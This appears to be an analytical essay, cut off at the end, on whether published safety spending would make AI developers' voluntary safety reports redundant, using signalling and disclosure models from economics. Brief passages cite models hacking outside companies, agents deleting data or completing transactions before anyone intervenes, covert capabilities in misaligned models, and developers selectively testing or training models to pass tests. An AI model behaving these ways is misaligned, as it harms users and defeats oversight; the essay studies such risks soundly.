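# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Safety Spending and What Voluntary Safety Reports Tell Outsiders

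## Safety spending, safety reports and the question of disclosure

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders who want to know how seriously such a company takes safety can look for its safety spending and its safety reports, which describe its precautions and the dangers of its models. Developers publish these reports regularly but seldom publish their spending. A disclosure mandate would legally require developers to publish their spending figures or give them to a regulator. It is not obvious whether readers who have those figures would still learn anything from the reports.

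Safety spending is the money, staff or compute (computing capacity) that a developer puts into making its systems safe. Safety compute is the part of a developer's compute that goes to safety work. A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, and the choice of total greatly affects the result. A developer that uses 10 of its 200 units of compute for safety has a safety share of 5%, but the share rises to 20% if the total includes only the 50 units it uses for research.

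Safety spending is an input, so it doesn't measure what the work achieves. Two developers might each put 300 people on safety, and one team might find a dangerous flaw that the other misses.

A safety report is a developer's own published account of its safety work or its models' risks. Such reports include statements about inputs, procedures (what the company did, and how) and results (what it found). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published examples of each. On inputs, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security and makes one officer responsible for seeing that the policy gets sufficient resources, but gives no amount for either. On procedures, Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had run contractors' exchanges with its models without bioweapon filters for eleven months, according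 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On results, a September 2026 Anthropic document rated the risk that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) cause a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low" earlier.

### The kinds of report

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model gets close to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which they would halt development. None of the nine elements METR compares is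 a budget or a staffing level. A current example of a safety framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The company describes it as voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this type.

A system card accompanies a model and describes the tests its developer ran before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, is typical. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released and rated as very low in alignment risk, and that it found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5.

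A risk report assesses how much risk a developer's models, taken together, pose as of a given date. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues tried out the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic published the first regular report in February 2026 and now plans one every three to six months. The current one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, also covers a model that the company has no plans to release. Its section on misalignment presents an argument in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, followed by a list of limitations.

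Anthropic's policy lists what every risk report must contain: threat models, test results, safeguards, changes in practice since the last report, and a weighing of risks against benefits. The list does not include money, staff or compute, though one might expect a spending figure in such a report.

### Who reads them, and what they decide

Suppose a bank is considering letting an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) work inside its systems. The bank wants to know how often the model oversteps its instructions and whether anybody would notice in time. This worry is realistic. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic, before selling shares to the public, warned investors that agents could delete data or complete financial transactions before anyone could effectively intervene. Test results and safeguards matter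 more directly than the developer's total safety budget when the bank decides whether to buy the agent and how much access to give it.

Investors, who are now much more numerous, use the same facts to decide whether to buy the shares and at what price. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from its first public share sale on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company had warned prospective buyers that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. For a shareholder, safety spending is a cost as well as a protection, so a high figure could count for or against the company.

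Regulators and legislators decide what rules to write, whom to investigate and what further tests to ask for. National security officials, for example, could propose more evaluations of a model after receiving a report of a new cyber capability (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). Officials also use published accounts to work out what to ask next. In an August 2026 letter, the office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models hacked outside companies but had not released the logs. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a later letter, the office asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Asking what the runs covered seems right, because a finding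 of three incidents means little to someone who does not know which tests the company reviewed.

Other developers can borrow from a rival's report, and Kolt and colleagues expect them to revise their own safety policies when they learn of new risks. They can also use the report strategically, to judge how cautious they can be without falling behind. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic adds that commitments like this one may help avoid a race to the bottom, to the extent that other developers care about safety and invest in "legible demonstrations" that they do. A safety report could serve as such a demonstration,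 and so could an audited safety budget.

Employees decide whether to join, stay or raise an alarm, and they can compare a safety report with what they have seen at work. Anthropic has committed to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, it also told investors that straying from its safety commitments could cause a crisis with its employees and the public. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports released with each of OpenAI's major models, resigned in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his explanation that the companies building the technology "aren't being nearly careful enough".

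Most of these people lack the time and access to check a report, so some rely on outside reviewers who have both. These reviewers sometimes dispute a report's claims. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk from models that automate research. For the August report, METR saw a private version and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access varies between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no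 redactions. Reviewers are also unlikely to reveal spending. In the full external reviews that Anthropic's policy provides for, they may publish their criticisms but may not disclose proprietary details, which the company says include cost.

### When a report is informative

In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), company president Daniela Amodei claims significant progress and adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". This raises the question of what evidence readers should use to judge the claim.

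A report is informative if it should change a rational reader's estimate of how safe the developer or the model is. Whether it should depends on who else would have published the same report. Suppose that developers are either careful or careless, and that a reader gives a particular developer a probability of 0.5 of being careful. If careful and careless developers would publish the same report, reading it should leave her estimate at 0.5, even if every sentence in it is true.

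Now suppose that careful developers publish such a report 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 developers of each type, 90 careful and 30 careless ones publish. A developer that has published is therefore careful with probability 90/120, or 0.75. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(careful | report) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Ten careful developers and 70 careless ones publish no report, so the reader's estimate of the chance that such a developer is careful falls to 10/80, or 0.125. In this example, she learns more from a missing report than from a published one.

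A report is redundant if it adds nothing to what the reader can infer from other facts she can see, so the same report can be informative to one reader and redundant to another. Suppose spending is public, and 80 of the 100 careful developers spend heavily on safety but only 20 of the 100 careless ones do. When the reader learns that a developer spends heavily, her probability that it is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.8 before she opens any report. If careful and careless heavy spenders publish reports at the same rate, a report leaves her at 0.8 and is redundant. If they still publish at rates of 90% and 30%, then 72 careful and 6 careless heavy spenders publish, and a report raises her probability to 72/78, or about 0.92.

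### What readers can see, and two hypotheses

The example assumes that the reader sees safety spending exactly, which would require a fixed definition and an independent check of the company's books. She may instead see it with error, because the figure is rough or out of date, or because she cannot tell what the company counted. Or she may not see it at all and have only the report and her own guesses.

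Outsiders would probably see safety spending with some error, because the boundary of "safety" is hard to draw. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, employee misconduct and worrying behaviour by the models themselves. A company could defend classifying this as either safety spending or ordinary corporate security, and its published figure would rise or fall accordingly. It could also relabel existing work as safety without changing the work.

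Developers may also disclose more to some audiences than to others. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information on risks and safeguards with governments, one another and independent experts, but share commercially sensitive details of development, including resources, only with governments. A regulator might then know a developer's exact safety spending while customers knew nothing about it.

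There are two opposed hypotheses about how publishing safety spending would affect safety reports. One is that it would make the reports redundant. Readers cannot watch a developer's safety teams at work, the argument goes, so they treat a thorough report as a sign that the company has paid people to do thorough work. If they knew how much the company spent, they would no longer need that sign. Careful companies would then have little left to prove by writing reports, and careless companies with good writers would lose their advantage.

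The rival hypothesis is that published spending makes reports more credible and easier to interpret. A developer will hesitate to exaggerate how much its safety work has grown if an audited spending figure could soon show otherwise. Spending also helps readers judge how hard the company looked for problems. "We found no sign of dangerous capabilities" is weak evidence if three people worked for a week and much stronger evidence if a hundred people worked for half a year. Reports may also help readers interpret spending figures, which are hard to understand without some account of what the money bought.

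In the example, the hypotheses make different predictions about a reader who has settled on 0.8 after learning that a developer spends heavily. If spending disclosure makes reports redundant, reading the report should not change her estimate. If it makes them more credible, the report should raise her estimate well above 0.8, and perhaps past 0.92, because careless developers would now find it riskier to publish the same claims. Both predictions depend on how developers respond to the mandate, and a company that knows its budget will be public may change both its spending and its reports.

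## Theory: when a voluntary report should be believed

In the earlier example, a report was informative because careful developers were more likely than careless ones to publish it. It isn't obvious why, since a careless developer also wants customers and regulators to think it is careful, and it can hire people to write a good report. Suppose nobody outside the company can see its safety spending, so readers must rely on the report alone. Economists have several models of this situation, and their results differ because they make different assumptions about what readers can check and how much a false or one-sided report hurts the company.

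### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make, that nobody can check and that brings no penalty if it is false. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

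Readers learn least when every developer wants to seem as safe as possible, whatever the truth. Suppose readers rated a developer 80 out of 100 if it wrote "our models are safe" and 40 if it wrote something weaker. Every developer would write the stronger sentence, including those that deserve a 10. Readers who understand this will ignore the sentence and give every developer the average rating. Economists call this pooling, meaning that different types of developer act alike and so reveal nothing.

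Interests can also overlap. A developer wants a bank to trust its agent, but not so much that the bank gives the agent free rein and suffers an expensive accident. Suppose that quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that each developer would like the reader's estimate to exceed the truth by b. If developers below some threshold t say "low" and the rest say "high", readers estimate t/2 for the low group and (1 + t)/2 for the high group. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent when its preferred estimate, t + b, lies halfway between the two:

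t + b = t/2 + 1/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, developers whose quality is below 0.3 admit that it is low. If b is 0.25 or more, there is no such threshold and the report is again uninformative.

Statements about priorities and culture fit the cheap talk model well, since outsiders can't check whether a company's leaders really put safety first. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit ethical commitments cannot on their own signal ethical intent. The people who write them may be honest about their intentions, but the company may still behave differently. Test results are less like cheap talk, because an outsider with access to the AI model could rerun many of the tests in a system card.

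### When a false claim carries a penalty

Let G be what a developer gains from a false claim, p the probability that somebody detects the lie, and F the penalty if they do. The penalty might be a fine, but it could also be lost customers or the departure of angry employees. A developer that cares only about money will not lie if

p × F > G

Suppose a false claim would win a contract worth $20 million in profit. To deter the lie, the penalty has to exceed $400 million if the chance of detection is 5%, or $40 million if it is 50%. When the penalty is large enough, only developers for which the claim is true will make it, so readers can believe it. Honest developers lose nothing, as long as checkers don't mistake true claims for false ones.

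The wording of a claim affects p. Anthropic stated that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and someone with the logs could show that number to be wrong, which nobody could do for a claim like "we take safety very seriously". A careless developer that fears a penalty can therefore make vague claims instead, so readers have some reason to give more weight to reports with specific figures.

For many definite claims, though, p is probably still small. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight. Since then, an executive order of June 2 has called on companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Government testers might catch a false claim about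 what a model can do, but they would be much less likely to catch one about how many people had worked on making it safe.

### Unravelling

Now suppose a developer can withhold a fact but can't lie about it, because readers can check whatever it publishes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach, known as verifiable disclosure, to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Imagine five developers whose safety quality is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Readers know the five levels but not which developer has which. Each developer wants the highest rating it can get and can publish its level for free.

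If all five stay silent, readers rate each of them at the average, which is 50. The developers at 75 and 100 can raise their ratings by publishing, so they do. The silent group is now 0, 25 and 50, with an average of 25. The developer at 50 can double its rating by publishing, so it does too. That leaves 0 and 25, with an average of 12.5, and the developer at 25 publishes. Only the developer at 0 has nothing to gain, and readers correctly take its silence to mean 0.

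This process is called unravelling. It makes voluntary reports very informative, and silence informative as well. Readers can also reach the same result in one step by assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, credit Milgrom and Roberts (1986) with showing that this scepticism can induce a company to disclose everything.

Unravelling is most plausible for facts that every developer has and that readers can check and compare, such as a model's score on a public test of hacking ability. If most developers publish the score, readers should wonder why one doesn't. The argument is weaker for an overall judgement, such as Anthropic's rating of a risk as "low", because developers have no common scale for such ratings and experts who see the same evidence can disagree. Unravelling also requires readers to work through the rounds of reasoning,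 or at least behave as if they had. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people do.

If unravelling applied to safety spending, the developer that spends the largest share of its budget on safety would publish that share, and the others would have to follow. Developers seldom publish such figures, so at least one of the assumptions behind unravelling must be false. Perhaps readers can't verify the figure or don't agree that more spending is better. Publishing may also have drawbacks for developers, or some may never have added up the number.

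### Why some silence survives

Verrecchia (1983) showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value is equally likely. A developer's payoff is the reader's estimate of its quality, minus a cost c if it publishes. Suppose that developers above a threshold t publish and the others don't. Silent developers then have an average quality of t/2, which is how readers rate them. A developer exactly at the threshold gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent, and it must be indifferent between the two:

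t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c = 0.1, developers with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and readers rate all of them at 0.1. That rating is unfair to a developer with quality 0.19, but publishing would leave it with only 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. Once c reaches 0.5, no developer gains by publishing.

The cost of writing a report is probably minor for companies of this size. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. A more serious cost is that rivals and attackers read the reports too. A full account of how a model's safeguards fail would help people get around them. Verrecchia's model assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same for every company, but this cost varies. The developer with the most dangerous model may have both the best reason to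 withhold details and the most embarrassing details to withhold, so readers will find it hard to tell why it withheld them.

Some developers may stay silent even if publishing is free. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, trace the literature on this possibility to Dye (1985). In this kind of model, readers don't know whether a developer has evidence to disclose. Suppose each developer has evidence of its quality with probability q, and a developer without evidence can't prove that it has none. Those with evidence publish it if their quality is above a threshold t.

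The silent developers are now a mixture. A share 1 − q of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share qt have evidence but hide it, and their average quality is t/2. A reader who sees silence should therefore estimate quality at

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer at the threshold is indifferent if this estimate equals t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

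qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

When q = 0.75, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have nothing to publish, and another quarter because they are hiding poor quality. Readers can't separate these groups, so they rate every silent developer at 1/3. If q rises to 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.09 and unravelling is nearly complete.

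I think of q as the reader's confidence that the company looked.

 

For many of the dangers that AI models might pose, that confidence is low, because no standard test exists and a company may not have tried to invent one. Dye's model fits safety reports well in this respect, but it treats q as a matter of luck, while a developer chooses which tests to run and may prefer not to know the answer. A fixed list of contents, like the one in Anthropic's policy, helps with this problem, because a reader who finds a listed item missing can be fairly sure the company had something to put there.

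### Selective testing and reporting

A developer that runs many tests can publish only the flattering results. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe model passes 20% of the time by luck. A reader who initially gives the model a 0.5 probability of being safe, then sees one pass from one run, should raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. If the developer instead ran the test five times privately and published a single pass, the result would be weaker evidence, because an unsafe model passes at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. A reader who knew about the five runs would raise the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.67), or 0.60.

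Dai and colleagues study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then can run more in private and disclose whichever results it likes. Readers don't know how many more it can run. To adapt their main example, suppose a bank gives an AI agent no access if the probability that it is safe is below 1/3, full access if the probability is above 2/3, and limited access in between. After the public test, the bank puts the probability at 1/2, so it gives the agent limited access. The developer is tempted to run a decisive test in private, because it can publish a good result to get the agent full access, or withhold a bad one and hope the agent keeps limited access.

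The bank can anticipate this, so it becomes suspicious when it hears nothing more. Dai and colleagues show that if readers are uncertain enough about how many extra tests are possible, a sender with this temptation does worse than if it could commit to disclosing everything. The freedom to hide results can therefore hurt the developer as well as the reader. If readers know the maximum number of extra tests, the problem disappears, because the developer can run that many and publish them all.

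Dai and colleagues draw a parallel with the drug industry, where companies register some clinical trials in advance but can run others after a drug's approval. They cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials legally required to submit results to the US drug regulator did so within the one-year limit.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, are more optimistic. In their model all testing is private, but readers know how likely a sender is to be able to run one test, two tests and so on, and they adjust for it. In the earlier example, an unsafe model passes the test 20% of the time. If half of developers can run it once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on, an unsafe model gets at least one pass a third of the time on average. A reader who sees a pass should then put the probability that the model is safe at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. If she needs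 0.75 to buy the product, a published pass is still enough. The hidden repeats make each pass weaker evidence, and in equilibrium the developer compensates by choosing a tougher test.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Arieli and Stewart's example, the buyer can only buy or not buy, so a developer whose evidence is just good enough to make the sale has nothing to gain from another secret test. The bank above can also grant limited access, so the developer can still gain from one. Many decisions about AI also have intermediate options, including how much access to give an agent and how closely to supervise it.

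Selective testing describes one weakness in safety reports well, since readers can't count the tests a company left out. Rep. Casar's office raised this problem when it asked what Anthropic's test runs covered. Studies of published reports have also found gaps. But both papers assume that test results are independent once we know whether the model is safe, and repeated AI tests may share a blind spot. In that case, even a company that publishes every result could mislead its readers and itself. A developer can also train a model until it passes a known test, which is different from repeating the test on an unchanged model.

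### How the threat of audit can make firms say less

Lyon and Maxwell examined whether critics could solve the problem in environmental reports by punishing companies that publish only good news. They say a company greenwashes when it discloses positive information about its performance without fully disclosing the negative, to create an overly favourable image. One of their examples is a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. Another is a US government programme that let electric utilities report on individual projects rather than their total emissions. Participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their total emissions rose.

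In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities. Each may turn out well or badly, and the firm may not learn which. An activist may audit the firm and penalise it for publishing a good result while hiding a bad one. The following example simplifies the model and applies it to AI developers.

Suppose each developer could have results from two safety tests and has each result half the time. A good result is worth 1 to the developer's reputation and a bad one 0. If a result is missing, readers assign whatever they expect on average. Well-regarded developers get good results 80% of the time and poorly regarded ones 20% of the time. Now take a developer with one good result and one bad one. Without audits, it does best by publishing only the good one. Suppose instead that hiding the bad result carries an expected penalty of 0.6:

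| What the developer publishes | Payoff if well regarded | Payoff if poorly regarded |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the good result | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 1.27 | 0.22 |

The poorly regarded developer now publishes everything, but the well-regarded one stays silent because silence does it little harm. Of 100 well-regarded developers, on average 25 have no results, 10 have one bad result and one missing, 1 has two bad results, and 8 have one good and one bad. All 44 stay silent. Their combined expected value is 25 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 + 8 × 1, or 56, which averages to 1.27 each. Readers know that most of the silent developers have nothing to report, so they still think fairly well of all of them.

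Lyon and Maxwell reach the same conclusion in their full model. More pressure from activists reduces greenwash and gets firms with low expected performance to disclose more, but deters some firms with high expected performance from disclosing at all. Lyon and Maxwell also find that a good internal system for tracking environmental performance discourages greenwash among firms with low expected performance. In Dye's terms, such a system raises q.

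Field evidence suggests that scrutiny from civil society and global norms of transparency are key factors in whether companies disclose selectively. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes the study behind this finding, which looked at companies that published many minor environmental indicators but not the consequential ones.

AI developers have a similar reason to worry about publishing. METR's reviewers and Rep. Casar's office could challenge Anthropic in detail partly because Anthropic had published detailed claims. A developer can give critics less to work with by publishing less, but one that has promised regular risk reports can't go silent without people noticing. It is more likely to keep publishing and become vaguer. Lyon and Maxwell's model leaves out this option because it treats every disclosure as a hard fact.

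### Costly signals

A developer can also try to prove that it is careful by doing something that a careless one wouldn't. The idea goes back to Spence (1973). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his argument. Employers can't see how able job applicants are, but they can offer a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If that education is sufficiently harder for less able applicants to get, only the able ones will get it.

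Let B be the value to an AI developer of a reputation for being careful. Suppose a signal costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 6. If B is 4, only the careful developer sends the signal, so readers can tell the two apart. This is called a separating outcome. If B rises to 10, the careless developer sends it too, and readers can no longer tell them apart. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion, B may be very large, so a signal that once would have separated careful developers from careless ones might no longer do so.

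Whether a safety report works as a costly signal depends on what is in it. A developer that has already tested thoroughly only has to write up the results, but a careless one would have to do the testing first or invent it. Rosenstock compares signals by how easy they are to fake. Only an agile gazelle can leap high when it sees a predator, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Similarly, a detailed account of how a company found and fixed a flaw is harder to fake than a page of principles. Rosenstock also warns that signals lose their meaning once people reward them, because companies learn to produce them without having the qualities they are supposed to show.

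CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to make good on them, and they use a fourfold classification from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
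- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered over time. An example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

One of CSET's case studies compares OpenAI, which published a system card with GPT-4, and Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET judged Anthropic's delay to be a credible signal because the company gave up potential revenue. CSET thought the system card was a less effective signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the earlier launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it.

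Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though the lost lead is plausible. But a large loss isn't enough to make the delay a credible signal, because Spence's condition requires that the delay would have been worse for a careless company. A careless Anthropic would have lost the same revenue but cared less about avoiding a race, so it would have gained less from waiting. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic was careful, though it would be weaker evidence if the company also had commercial reasons to wait.

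OpenAI's leadership seems to have cared about the comparison. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and she later claimed that the chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by lying to other directors to push her out. Hetzner (2024) reports the claim in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* and notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. If Toner is right, B was already substantial in 2023.

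OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a more recent candidate for a costly signal. Toner called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, "either by choice or because they have to". Either kind of pause could make models safer. A voluntary pause is also evidence of the company's priorities, while one that outside pressure would have forced on any developer reveals little about them.

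Even a convincing signal can go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial next to what the sender could later gain by breaking its word. Another, the type shift problem, is that the sender's intentions may change, for example because different people take charge.

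Their argument is about states, but it also applies to companies if the rewards of being ahead keep growing and if a company's caution depends on who works there. Both conditions seem realistic. Axios lists several senior people in safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. A company can also escape its public commitments more easily if it can revise them, as Anthropic can with its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

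Finally, a sacrifice can't work as a signal if readers don't see it. A developer that moves 300 people from new products to safety gives up a lot, and a careless rival might not be willing to do the same. But while both budgets are secret, outsiders can't tell which company made the sacrifice. The careful developer has to show it some other way, such as publishing test results that would be hard to produce without those 300 people.

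## Theory: what a report adds once spending can be seen

If a disclosure mandate made budgets public, outsiders could see which developer had moved 300 people to safety work. Whether they would still learn anything from a report depends on what they want to know and how well the spending figure measures it.

### When the figure is enough

Suppose a government buys AI only from developers that spend at least $200 million a year on safety, and an auditor certifies each developer's figure. A safety report is redundant for the official who checks eligibility, because she needs only the certified figure and nothing in the report could change her decision.

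Few readers are in this position. For a bank considering an AI agent, the developer's safety spending is only a clue to how the agent will behave, though it could be a very good one if careful developers spend sums that careless ones wouldn't.

Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth $100 million. A careful developer values the accidents it prevents, so each dollar of safety spending is worth 60 cents to it before any gain in reputation. For a careless developer, each dollar is worth only 10 cents. Spending $150 million therefore has a net cost of $60 million for the careful developer, which the reputation more than repays. The careless one would lose $135 million to gain $100 million, so it doesn't try. In general, spending S separates the two types when

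0.4S < 100 < 0.9S

or when S is between about $111 million and $250 million. This is Spence's signalling argument with the budget as the signal. A reader who sees a budget of $150 million already knows that the developer is careful, so she doesn't need a report to tell her.

The hypothesis that disclosing spending would make reports redundant relies on something like this example, which may be unrealistic for two reasons. A careless developer may have other reasons to spend heavily, since a company with many customers needs filters and security staff whatever its leaders think about catastrophic risk. It may also value the reputation more than the example assumes. If the reputation were worth $300 million, careless developers would spend $150 million too, and careful ones would have to spend over $333 million to stand out.

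More importantly, a careful developer may still be bad at making its models safe.

### Equal spending, different results

Suppose all developers spend $200 million on safety, but some of their programmes work better than others. A reader who knows this gives a particular model a 0.7 probability of being safe. An outside laboratory then runs a test that 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass.

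Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 630 of those pass. Of the 300 unsafe models, 60 pass. The reader's estimate after a pass is therefore

P(safe | pass) = 630 / (630 + 60) = 0.91

The models that fail include 70 safe ones and 240 unsafe ones, so after a failure her estimate is

P(safe | fail) = 70 / (70 + 240) = 0.23

The spending figure could never have told her which group a model was in, because it is the same for both.

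These differences are large enough to affect decisions. Suppose a bank gains $1 million from using a safe agent and loses $4 million from using an unsafe one, so it should use an agent only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.8. With the spending figure alone, the bank should turn down every agent. If it also sees the test results, it can use the 690 agents that passed, gaining $630 million on the safe ones and losing $240 million on the unsafe ones. Its net gain is $390 million, or $390,000 for each of the 1,000 agents tested.

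If nobody verifies the results, developers whose models failed would also claim to have passed, so the claim doesn't change the reader's estimate of 0.7.

Spending still matters in this example because it determines the reader's initial estimate that the model is safe. If a developer had spent so little that the reader put this probability at only 0.3, a verified pass would raise her estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the bank should still turn the agent down. Spending on the test matters too. If a more expensive search for flaws cut the share of unsafe models that pass from 20% to 5%, a pass would raise a starting estimate of 0.7 to 0.98. A reader who sees both the budget and the result can learn more than from either alone.

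### Why a visible investment still needs a performance report

Kanodia and Lee (1998) studied a similar problem in accounting, which is why investors need regular performance reports from a firm whose investments they can already see. Jiang (2025) explains their model in *Module 5*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University.

The owners of a firm know how profitable a project is likely to be. They decide how much to invest in it and then sell the firm before the project pays off. Buyers see the investment exactly but don't know the expected profitability. Before the sale, the firm publishes an accounting report that equals the project's eventual return plus random error. Setting risk aside, the owners can expect a price of

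investment × [β × true profitability + (1 − β) × inferred profitability]

where β measures the precision of the report on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inferred profitability is what buyers conclude from the owners' choices.

Without a report, β is 0 and the true profitability drops out of the formula. The owners of a poor project then gain as much from a large investment as the owners of a good project, so buyers can't take a large investment as proof of a good project. With a report, the owners of a poor project expect bad results to lower the price, and the more they invest, the more this costs them.

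The same reasoning can apply to safety programmes. Suppose readers value each dollar of safety spending at $2 if the programme is effective and 50 cents if it isn't, and the two kinds of programme are equally common. Each developer can spend $100 million or nothing. Without reports, both kinds of developer spend the $100 million. Readers value each dollar at the average of $1.25, so each developer gains a net $25 million. The half with ineffective programmes have each spent $100 million on work worth $50 million.

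Now add a performance report with β = 0.75, and suppose that readers take heavy spending as a sign of an effective programme. The developer with the ineffective programme can expect readers to value each dollar at

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875

or less than the dollar costs. It would lose $12.5 million, so it spends nothing. The developer with the effective programme gains $100 million. Heavy spending now does indicate an effective programme, as it could not without the report.

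In the full model, firms also choose how precise their reports are. Jiang shows that the firm with the least profitable project chooses an uninformative report and that precision rises with profitability up to a limit. The limit exists because the current owners dislike risk more than the buyers do. An early report resolves some of the uncertainty while the owners still hold the firm, so they bear risk they would rather have sold. If buyers already knew the project's profitability, both sides would be better off without a report.

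The better firms also overinvest, to make it harder for worse ones to imitate them. If owners are twice as averse to risk as buyers, Jiang's formulas imply that β approaches 0.73 for the most profitable firms. These firms invest about 27% more than they would if they issued equally precise reports but buyers knew their profitability.

For AI safety, the overinvestment is less worrying than it is in the model. An oversized factory wastes its owners' money, but extra safety work may protect people who neither own the developer nor buy from it. A bigger difficulty is that the report in Kanodia and Lee's model may contain errors but is unbiased, and the owners can't rewrite it after seeing the results. An outside laboratory's test results could come close to meeting these conditions. A system card that a developer writes about its own AI model is further from meeting them, so Kanodia and Lee's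 finding mostly supports having test results verified.

### When the figure contains errors

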